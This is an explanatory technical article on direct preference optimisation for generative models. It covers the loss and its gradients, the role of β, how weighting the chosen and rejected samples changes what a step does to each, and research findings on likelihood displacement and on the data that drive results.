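# How the weight on chosen and rejected samples changes what direct preference optimisation teaches a generative model

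## Direct preference optimisation and where weights enter its loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two outputs, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training raises the model's probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Researchers have since applied it to speech, images and video, and many have changed how much weight each output in the pair gets.

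Here, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-probability of a response is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others. For image and video models that generate by removing noise, the probability of an output takes a lot of computation, so a prediction error is used in its place.

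Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning, which minimises −log π(y | x) on example responses to raise the probability of each one. Preference data are triples of a prompt x, a chosen sample y⁺ and a rejected sample y⁻. In the original recipe, the fine-tuned model wrote both responses and people picked the better one. Later datasets often do this differently. UltraFeedback, a common one, collects responses from several language models and has GPT-4 choose. Before preference training starts, the developer freezes a copy of the model as the reference model, π_ref, and DPO measures every change against it.

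### The loss for one pair

The log-ratio of a sample is

Δ = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

It is zero at the start, positive if training has raised the sample's probability and negative if training has lowered it. With Δ⁺ for the chosen sample and Δ⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity inside σ is the margin. The function σ turns it into the predicted probability that the judge prefers y⁺. β is a positive setting, for which Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

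*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen sample and 0.1 for the rejected one. Long responses have far lower probabilities, but these values make the arithmetic easy. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training raises the chosen sample's probability to 0.5 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.05, then Δ⁺ = log 1.25 = 0.223 and Δ⁻ = log 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.916, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.092, and the loss is 0.648.

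Suppose instead that the chosen sample's probability falls to 0.2 and the rejected sample's to 0.01. Δ⁺ is −0.693 and Δ⁻ is −2.303, so the difference is 1.609, the margin is 0.161 and the loss is 0.616. The loss is lower than before, even though the model is half as likely as the reference to produce the chosen sample. The total probability of all other outputs has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

The loss depends only on a difference between the chosen and rejected samples, so it can fall while the probabilities of both fall. Cho and colleagues point out that driving the rejected sample's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen sample's. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, find the same limitation using statistics. They treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which response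 is preferred, and show that a predictor that minimises the expected loss also ranks pairs as accurately as possible. But the ranking compares the probabilities' ratios to the reference model, not the probabilities themselves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the chosen sample's probability.

DPO can lower the log-probability of chosen samples as well as rejected ones. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model called CosyVoice with human recordings as chosen samples and the model's own output as rejected ones. After DPO at β = 0.1, the average log-probability per token had fallen by 0.348 on the recordings and by 1.448 on the model's original outputs. The gap had widened, which is what the loss is designed to achieve, but the word error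 rate of the generated speech had risen from 3.87% to 4.59%. A fall in the chosen samples' log-probability does not necessarily make the speech worse. When the chosen samples came from a stronger speech synthesiser, their log-probability fell by nearly as much (0.318), and the word error rate improved to 3.27%.

### The gradient

Write m for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference model's terms are constants, so they drop out. What remains is

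∇loss = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A gradient descent step adds the direction that raises the chosen sample's likelihood and subtracts the direction that raises the rejected sample's likelihood, with the same coefficient, βσ(−m), on both.

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the pair becomes better separated. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It is above 0.5 when the margin is negative, meaning that the pair's ratio has moved the wrong way since the start. Rafailov and colleagues considered the factor important because, in their experiments, the language model could degenerate without it.

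At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a difference in log-ratios of 20, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected samples has changed by a factor of about 485 million. Small shifts can produce a change this large because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a shift of 0.1 on each of 200 tokens is enough.

So standard DPO already weights pairs unevenly. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up the factor for each of 1,000 pairs during training. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total early on, close to an even split, and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). A thousand epochs is far more than is usual, but they also found that the weight concentrated on a small subset of pairs within three epochs in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

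### Where the loss comes from

DPO began as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback. That procedure first fits a reward function r(x, y) to the judge's preferences. It then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the samples that the trained model produces. This problem has an exact solution:

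π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This model is the optimum because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The trained model, π, affects only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

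The trouble is Z(x), since nobody can sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not the response, so it cancels and leaves σ(β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻]). Fitting this probability to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, which requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

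The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and Wills and colleagues show what happens when that assumption fails. For any three responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero, so the loss cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, however large the model is.

### What β does

If judges prefer y⁺ over y⁻ with probability p, the expected loss on that pair is lowest when the margin equals log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.9 this is 2.2. Reaching that margin takes a difference in log-ratios of 22 at β = 0.1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5. This is what people usually mean when they say a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

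But β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β can keep the model closer to the reference by shrinking its updates. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. At the smallest values of β, the model hardly moved from the reference. Divergence from the reference was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and was lower, at 0.54, when β was 0.01.

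Vu and colleagues saw the textbook pattern instead. In their run on human recordings, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 made the chosen samples' log-probability fall ten times as far, and the word error rate went to 29.78%. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, and Kruzhilov notes that such optimisers partly hide the effect of β on step size. That probably accounts for most of the disagreement, and may also explain why descriptions of β conflict. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a separate β for each pair, associates smaller values with staying closer to the reference. This fits a run whose steps are too small to move the model far, but the reverse holds at the optimum.

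### Four things called weighting

The word "weighting" covers several changes to this loss. The one at issue here puts separate coefficients on the two log-ratios:

−log σ( β[aΔ⁺ − bΔ⁻] )

Standard DPO has a = b = 1. Doubling both a and b is the same as doubling β, so the new parameter is the ratio b/a, the rejected weight. The table compares it with the other changes by the coefficients each puts on the two gradients, where s is σ(−margin).

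| Change | Coefficient on the chosen sample | Coefficient on the rejected sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | βs | βs |
| Balance inside the pair | aβs | bβs |
| Pair weight w | wβs | wβs |
| Token weights w_t | βs·w_t on each token | βs·w_t on each token |
| Added supervised term, strength α | βs + α | βs |

A new β keeps the two columns equal, but it also changes s, because the margin itself contains β.

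**Balance inside the pair.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, set a = 1 and give b a value between 0 and 1. A look back at the worked pair shows what this does. Under standard DPO, the outcome in which both probabilities fell has the lower loss, 0.616 against 0.648. With b = 0.5 the order flips: 0.671 when both fell, 0.665 when the chosen sample rose. With b = 2 it is 0.517 against 0.616, so the preference for the outcome in which both fell gets stronger. The general rule is that if both log-ratios drop by the same amount c, the standard margin stays put, while the weighted margin changes by β(b − a)c. With b above a, sinking both samples together lowers the loss by itself. No choice of β can do that. (Which outcome training actually reaches is another matter, and depends on the gradients.)

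The derivation also fails when the weights are unequal. Substituting the two rewards into a·r(x, y⁺) − b·r(x, y⁻) leaves a term (a − b)β log Z(x) that Yang and colleagues' loss does not contain. One can define the reward so that log Z(x) is zero, but then adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the predicted preference, which it never does under Bradley–Terry. The weighted loss is best seen as a design choice that needs experimental support.

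A pair weight multiplies the whole loss for one pair, so it changes how much that pair counts relative to others but not the balance between its chosen and rejected samples. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights comparisons by how reliable their labels seem. Weighted preference optimisation, one of the methods that Vu and colleagues tested, gives more weight to pairs whose samples are both fairly likely under the current model. A pair weight is easy to confuse with a separate β for each pair, since both change the size of the step. However, a new β also changes the difference in log-ratios needed to reach the margin at which the pair's expected loss is lowest, while a pair weight changes neither that difference nor the margin.

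**Token weights.** Since a response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, each token can have its own weight. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompt the language model to compare the two responses and base the weights on its attention to each token. *PORT* (2026) estimates each token's quality from the model's raw output scores, to discount the corrupted parts of a noisy pair without discounting the whole pair. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights only the rejected tokens, between 0 and 1, where 1 is standard DPO. The categories overlap here, because giving every rejected token a weight of 0.5 produces exactly the weighted loss with b/a = 0.5.

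**An added supervised term.** The last option adds −α log π(y⁺ | x), the weighted fine-tuning loss on the chosen sample, to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1 and α = 1, which are common settings, the supervised part of the gradient's push on the chosen sample is at least ten times the DPO part. At the start of training it is twenty times, since s is 0.5. As the pair separates, s goes to zero and the push on the rejected sample fades, but the supervised term keeps its weight α. On their example pair, the loss behaved much like plain DPO at α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, while α = 10 moved the model far from the reference.

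## What one training step does to the chosen and the rejected sample

The coefficients a and b set how strongly a training step pushes on each sample, but they don't determine whether each probability rises or falls. The model computes both probabilities with the same parameters, so pushing down the rejected sample's probability usually also pushes down the chosen sample's. If the two samples are similar, this downward effect can be larger than the upward push on the chosen sample, making the chosen sample less likely.

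### The effect of a single step

Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) with respect to the model's parameters, and g⁻ the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x). Each gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises that sample's log-probability fastest. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by

ηβs( a·g⁺ − b·g⁻ )

where s is σ(−margin), computed with the weighted margin. If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient and the parameter change (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the products). Taking out the factor ηβs, which is positive and the same for both samples, leaves

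change in the chosen log-probability ≈ a‖g⁺‖² − b⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

change in the rejected log-probability ≈ a⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − b‖g⁻‖²

Here ‖g⁺‖² is the squared length of the chosen gradient and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the gradient overlap. The direct push on the chosen sample is a‖g⁺‖², which is always upward. Pushing the rejected sample down creates a drag of b⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, which grows with the rejected weight and the overlap.

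Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these formulas for DPO and a family of related losses in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They call the effect "gradient entanglement" because each sample's change depends on the other sample's gradient.

In standard DPO, where a = b = 1, subtracting the second line from the first gives ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. To first order, then, every step widens the gap between the two log-probabilities, and it can do so in three ways:

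- The chosen sample rises and the rejected one falls if the overlap is smaller than both squared lengths.
- Both fall if the overlap lies above ‖g⁺‖² and below ‖g⁻‖².
- Both rise if the overlap lies above ‖g⁻‖² and below ‖g⁺‖².

When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected samples trended upwards together for Mistral 7B, especially late in training, and downwards together for Llama-3 8B. The gap between them widened in both runs.

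### The range of weights that separates a pair

Suppose the overlap is positive. From the first formula, the chosen sample rises if b/a is below ‖g⁺‖²/⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. From the second, the rejected sample falls if b/a is above ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩/‖g⁻‖². Both happen when

⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ / ‖g⁻‖² < b/a < ‖g⁺‖² / ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

The lower end can never exceed the upper end. This follows from dividing both sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩² ≤ ‖g⁺‖²‖g⁻‖², by ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩‖g⁻‖². The two ends are equal only if the gradients point in the same direction. Otherwise, some rejected weight works for the pair, at least for one small step.

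If ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and the overlap is 5, the range runs from 5/9 (about 0.56) to 4/5 (0.8), so standard DPO lies above it. In the table, a stays at 1 and b varies.

| Rejected weight b/a | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 2 | −6 | −13 | +7 |

With a weight of 0.7, the gap between the chosen and rejected samples grows by 1.8 instead of 3. The ordinary DPO margin is this gap multiplied by β, so anyone who judges a run by its margin will prefer the larger weight, even though it makes the chosen sample less likely.

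The top row is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen sample. On this pair, it raises the rejected sample more than the chosen one. The gap between them shrinks for any weight on the rejected sample below 0.25, but the weighted loss still improves because it depends on aΔ⁺ − bΔ⁻ rather than Δ⁺ − Δ⁻.

The width of the range depends on the angle between the gradients. Their cosine similarity, ρ, is the overlap divided by the product of their lengths, here 5/(2 × 3) = 0.83. The upper end of the range is 1/ρ² times the lower end, which is a factor of 4 at ρ = 0.5, 1.44 in the example and 1.02 at ρ = 0.99.

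Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the same range for the inverse ratio, a/b, and call it the "disentanglement band". On a logarithmic scale its width is 2|log ρ|. They aim for the middle, where random variation in the ratio is least likely to take it out of the band. In terms of the rejected weight, the middle is

b/a = ‖g⁺‖ / ‖g⁻‖

which is 0.67 in the example. At this weight the two parts of the update, a·g⁺ and b·g⁻, have equal length. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same balance, by dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting.

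If the two gradients are equally long, the range runs from ρ to 1/ρ, with standard DPO in the middle. A large overlap therefore lowers the chosen sample's probability only if the rejected gradient is also more than 1/ρ times as long as the chosen one. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so the rejected gradient would need to be only 11–25% longer. They report that it is often the longer of the two.

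Some changes to the loss also change b/a as a side effect. SimPO, a DPO variant that divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, has a rejected weight of |y⁺|/|y⁻|, so a rejected response twice as long as the chosen one gets half the weight. Adding a supervised term lowers the effective rejected weight to about 0.05 at the start of training when β = 0.1 and α = 1, which is low enough to raise the likelihood of both samples in the worked example. Chen and colleagues observed such joint rises with CPO, which has a supervised term, even when the overlap was small and the range therefore wide.

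They also tested whether moving the weight to the middle of the range helps, using a method that rescales the two gradients during training on Pythia, Mistral and Qwen models. The likelihood of the chosen sample more often held steady or rose while that of the rejected one fell, usually after a short initial phase. Benchmark gains were uneven. DPO's average score rose from 44.80 to 45.28 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.26 to 36.44 on Mistral-7B.

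The Mistral result is less impressive than it looks, because the unmodified run's low scores look more like the result of a broken run or evaluation than a typical effect of setting b/a to 1. That run scored at about the level of guessing on two multiple-choice tests, while most of the other losses averaged about 36 without any rescaling. Its scores on three tests matched those of another failed run to two decimals, yet its score on grade-school mathematics was normal.

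### Where the overlap comes from

When the overlap is negative, the trade-off disappears. The term −b⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ in the formula for the chosen sample becomes positive, so pushing the rejected sample down lifts the chosen one. If the overlap in the example were −1, with a = 1, the chosen sample would change by 4 + b and the rejected sample by −1 − 9b. Doubling b from 1 to 2 would raise the chosen sample's gain from 5 to 6. Any positive weight separates the pair. At zero overlap, the rejected weight has no first-order effect on the chosen sample.

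Single-token responses can have negative overlap because raising the probability of one leaves less for the others. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model in which only the last layer is trainable and M tokens are equally likely after the prompt. If the last layer receives the vector h, the overlap is −‖h‖²/M and the squared length of each gradient is (M − 1)‖h‖²/M. The cosine similarity is therefore −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five candidate tokens.

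Longer responses behave differently because they share tokens. Take two responses that differ in one word. Yuan and colleagues' analysis splits the chosen response into three parts:

1. Before the differing word, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so in standard DPO the upward and downward pushes cancel.
2. At the differing word, the two options compete, and the chosen word gains probability.
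3. After it, the tokens are the same but the contexts differ. The analysis assumes that the model is more confident of these shared tokens in the chosen response. More confident predictions have smaller gradients, so the downward push from the rejected response wins.

The fall is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer. Unequal weights also stop the pushes on the shared opening, before the differing word, from cancelling. This leaves a net coefficient of a − b, so a rejected weight above 1 pushes the opening's probability down and a weight below 1 pushes it up.

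To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine similarity between their gradients turned negative and the chosen response's log-probability rose. When both labels were followed by the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the similarity was positive and the chosen log-probability fell. The longer shared ending produced a higher similarity and a larger fall. For individual tokens, the gradients of the two label words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words had a similarity close to 1.

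The range is only approximate. In the runs with shared endings, the chosen sample fell even though the measured overlap never crossed the threshold at which it should. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. The formulas also cover only one pair and one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas real training averages over a batch and often uses an optimiser such as Adam. They therefore explain what raises or lowers the drag better than they predict the exact weight at which the chosen sample will start to fall.

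### Does the loss itself push the rejected sample harder?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer a different explanation that doesn't require overlap. They argue that the DPO loss by its nature lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. Their argument is theoretical, and they left experiments for later.

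They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability divided by its reference probability. The argument is easier to follow with the probabilities themselves, P⁺ and P⁻. The derivatives are then

∂loss/∂P⁺ = −βs/P⁺

∂loss/∂P⁻ = βs/P⁻

and the first is P⁻/P⁺ times the size of the second. In Feng and colleagues' version the ratio starts at 1 and falls below 1 once training has raised the chosen sample relative to the rejected one. They conclude that DPO concentrates on teaching the model what to avoid and neglects what to produce. Even on these terms the asymmetry depends on where the model is. If the rejected response is currently the more likely one, P⁻/P⁺ is above 1 and the larger derivative belongs to the chosen response.

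Many later papers use this argument. *SGDPO* (2025) adopts the derivatives and the ratio. *InfoPO* (2025) and Cho et al. focus on the factor 1/P⁻ and infer that updates become extremely large or unbounded as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

The trouble with this inference is that training does not adjust P⁺ and P⁻ directly. It adjusts parameters, and a change in the parameters affects a probability in proportion to that probability:

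∇P⁻ = P⁻·g⁻

By the chain rule, the rejected sample contributes (βs/P⁻) × P⁻·g⁻ = βs·g⁻ to the parameter gradient, because the factor 1/P⁻ cancels. The same happens for the chosen sample, which leaves the standard DPO gradient, with coefficients of equal size, βs, on the gradients of the two log-probabilities.

In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights to offset Feng and colleagues' ratio. They acknowledge that the log-probability gradients are "balanced by construction", but argue that the asymmetry still matters because it reflects how fast the two probabilities change during training. In their example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 after some training and the rejected one 0.02, so the derivative of the loss with respect to probability is five times as large for the rejected response. But that derivative measures how much the loss changes for a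 given change in probability, not how fast the probabilities change. Taking 0.01 from the rejected response halves its probability, while adding 0.01 to the chosen one raises it by a tenth.

To see what a step does, suppose each response is one token and the model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for every token. The probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, divided by their total. A standard DPO step raises the chosen token's logit by some small amount ε and lowers the rejected token's by the same ε. The results are:

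| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.92ε | −1.08ε |
| Change in probability | +0.092ε | −0.0216ε |

The chosen response's probability rises more than four times as fast as the rejected response's falls, although the derivatives with respect to probability suggest the reverse. The rejected response's log-probability, however, changes 17% faster than the chosen response's.

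Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version of this, although they too blame DPO's weaknesses on the P⁻/P⁺ ratio. They give each complete response its own logit and find that a DPO step changes the logits of the chosen and rejected responses by equal and opposite amounts, so each response's probability changes in proportion to its current value. Their proof assumes that the gradients of different responses' logits are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. If no response has much of the total probability, this assumption implies that the responses' gradients barely overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 that Yuan and colleagues measured between real responses.

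The two views differ most when the rejected response is already very unlikely. Suppose the pair is well separated, β is 0.1, and P⁻ falls by another factor of 1,000 while P⁺ stays the same. The derivative with respect to P⁻ becomes about 500 times larger, but the coefficient βs on the parameter gradient roughly halves because the margin has grown. The gradient g⁻ does not grow without limit to make up the difference. For a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the token itself and minus the probability of each other token. *GAW-PO* notes that the absolute values add up to 2(1 − p), which cannot exceed 2. *3D-Properties* (2024) also warns of an extremely large derivative for the rejected response, but its analysis of individual tokens finds that DPO may not cause numerical instability at that level.

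Under the formula 2(1 − p), a rejected token's gradient grows as training makes the token less likely, while a chosen token's gradient shrinks if the model becomes more confident of it. The total is 1 for a chosen token with probability 0.5 and almost 2 for a rejected token with probability 0.001. The rejected gradient is therefore about twice as large by this measure, whereas the probability ratio gives a factor of 500. This difference still matters when the overlap is large, because a longer rejected gradient lowers the upper end of the range for b/a. Feng and colleagues were right that rejected samples can come to dominate, but wrong about the cause and the size of the effect.

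Training runs also point to overlap. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M with standard DPO on pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of the chosen responses by 11.90. Either unequal derivatives or overlap could explain why the rejected responses fell faster. Unequal derivatives alone cannot explain why the chosen responses fell at all, because the derivative for the chosen response always acts to raise its probability, however weakly. Feng and colleagues' ratio therefore cannot account for that fall without overlap, which they describe informally when they remark that the two gradients would partly counteract each other if the responses were nearly identical.

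The two views lead to different weights. Equalising the derivatives with respect to probability requires b/a = P⁻/P⁺, which is 0.2 for the pair with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. Equalising the lengths of the two parts of the update requires a ratio of about 0.91 in the one-token model, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens. In that case the overlap is negative, so standard DPO already raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

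## What rejected samples contribute to learning

When the rejected weight b is 0, the model learns only from chosen samples, and when the chosen weight a is 0, it learns only from rejected ones. If training worked just as well with b = 0, there would be little reason to tune the rejected weight.

### Training on one side only

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the loss −log σ(βΔ⁺), whose gradient is −βσ(−βΔ⁺)·g⁺. This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, −g⁺, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the chosen sample becomes more likely. At β = 0.1, the factor starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 at a log-ratio of 20. Training with b = 0 is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning, but with less weight on samples the model has already learned.

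Setting a = 0 and b = 1 leaves

−log σ(−βΔ⁻) = log( 1 + [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]^β )

For a rejected sample, the factor fades as the sample becomes less likely. The sample's log-ratio can fall without limit, whereas a chosen sample's log-ratio has a ceiling because its probability cannot exceed 1. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that almost matches its training data. Under supervised training, a small deviation from the data shrinks exponentially, but if the sign of the gradient is reversed, the deviation grows exponentially. DPO's fading factor slows that growth but doesn't make the deviation shrink.

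In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried training on only the chosen or only the rejected samples. They used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and about 14,000 prompts from a human-labelled safety dataset. They suspected that many of the chosen responses were harmful, so their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), replaces the chosen sample with 11 responses from the model itself. It trains the model to widen the gap between the average log-ratio of these responses and the log-ratio of the rejected sample.

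In the table, separate reward models score harmfulness and helpfulness, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.61 |
| Supervised, human-chosen samples only | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.20 |
| Gradient ascent, rejected samples only | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.63 |
| DPO loss with a = 0 | −0.91 | −13.49 | – |
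| DPO, human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.61 |
| DPO, model's own responses as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.64 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.66 |

Gradient ascent lowers log π(y⁻ | x) with a constant coefficient. Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning, in which a model loses useful abilities along with the unwanted behaviour. However, the three scores they report suggest that the model barely changed, since all are within 0.15 of the original model's scores. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on only 20% of prompts, but most of the rest were probably ties, since a D²O variant with a similar win rate of 22% did at least as well as the original on 80% of prompts.

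The a = 0 loss removed harmful behaviour but lowered helpfulness by 1.63 points. Human-chosen samples did almost nothing to restore it, since DPO on the human-labelled pairs scored within 0.11 of the a = 0 run on both measures. When the model's own responses were the chosen samples, DPO reduced harmfulness much further and left helpfulness where it had started. D²O reduced harmfulness further still, but lost most of the helpfulness again.

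D²O depended heavily on the content of the comparison samples, which Duan and colleagues produced by giving the model extra instructions, including moral ones. Without those instructions, D²O's harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than the original model's. The self-generated dataset was also six times as large as the human-labelled one, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

A further test on a small Phi-3 model added better comparison samples, filtered by GPT-4o. The harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. A model can learn what to stop doing from rejected samples, but it still needs good examples of what to do instead.

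### The case that rejected samples matter little

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen samples. In their first theorem, they prove that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a good response that never occurs in the distribution supplying the pairs. If the response does occur, its probability rises when the model underestimates how often the response beats the alternatives, and falls when the model overestimates this.

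The coverage theorem cannot hold literally for a language model. In the earlier one-token example, where the chosen and rejected probabilities were 0.10 and 0.02, every other token's log-probability falls by 0.08ε because probabilities must add up to one. Shared parameters cause larger side effects. But the theorem's practical point still holds: the loss has no term that directly raises the probability of a response missing from the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO's solutions depend on which responses the data cover, and that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient.

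Pan and colleagues then work out which model minimises the loss. Write q⁺(y) for the frequency of response y among the chosen samples and q⁻(y) for its frequency among the rejected ones, and assume that the two sides of each pair are independent draws. For any two responses u and v, u beats v with frequency q⁺(u)q⁻(v) and loses with frequency q⁺(v)q⁻(u). The loss is lowest when the margin equals the log of the ratio between these frequencies:

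β[Δ(u) − Δ(v)] = log[ q⁺(u)/q⁻(u) ] − log[ q⁺(v)/q⁻(v) ]

For this to hold for every pair of responses, the model must be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ q⁺(y)/q⁻(y) ]^(1/β)

At β = 1, with rejected samples from the reference model, this is exactly the distribution of the chosen samples. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among chosen samples as among rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 relative to one equally common in both.

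The formula treats the two sides alike, so halving q⁻(y) has the same effect as doubling q⁺(y). The argument that rejected samples matter less depends on which responses become more or less common among them. If a response is rare among the chosen samples, with q⁺ = 0.001, tripling q⁻ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the ratio from 0.01 to 0.003. The model learns to give the response little probability in either case, so exactly how the rejected samples are bad makes little difference. But if q⁺ is 0.1, tripling q⁻ from 0.001 to 0.003 lowers the ratio from 100 to 33, so having good responses among the rejected samples matters a good deal.

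The strongest version of the argument concerns online training with fixed chosen samples, where the current model writes the rejected ones. If β is small, σ(−m) is close to 1/2 for every pair, so the rejected samples' contribution is proportional to the average of g⁻. Over the model's own samples, that average is zero:

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Lowering every response in proportion to how often the model produces it has no net effect, because the probabilities still have to add up to one. What remains is approximately the gradient of

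(β/2) · [ supervised loss on chosen samples + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The KL penalty arises because σ(−m) depends slightly on the rejected sample's log-ratio. If the chosen sample has weight a and the rejected sample has weight b, the same calculation gives a coefficient of aβ/2 on the supervised loss and b²β²/4 on the penalty, so doubling the rejected weight quadruples the penalty. In this setting, a large rejected weight makes training more conservative, as long as margins stay small and there are enough samples for the rejected gradients to average out.

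To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from two datasets. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. On UltraFeedback, they first kept the best response as the chosen sample and varied the rejected one. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses, ranged from 33.6 with the second-best response as the rejected sample to 36.5 with the worst. When they instead kept the worst response as the rejected sample and varied the chosen one, the score ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the score varied by 1.7 points when they changed the rejected sample and by 5.7 when they changed the chosen one.

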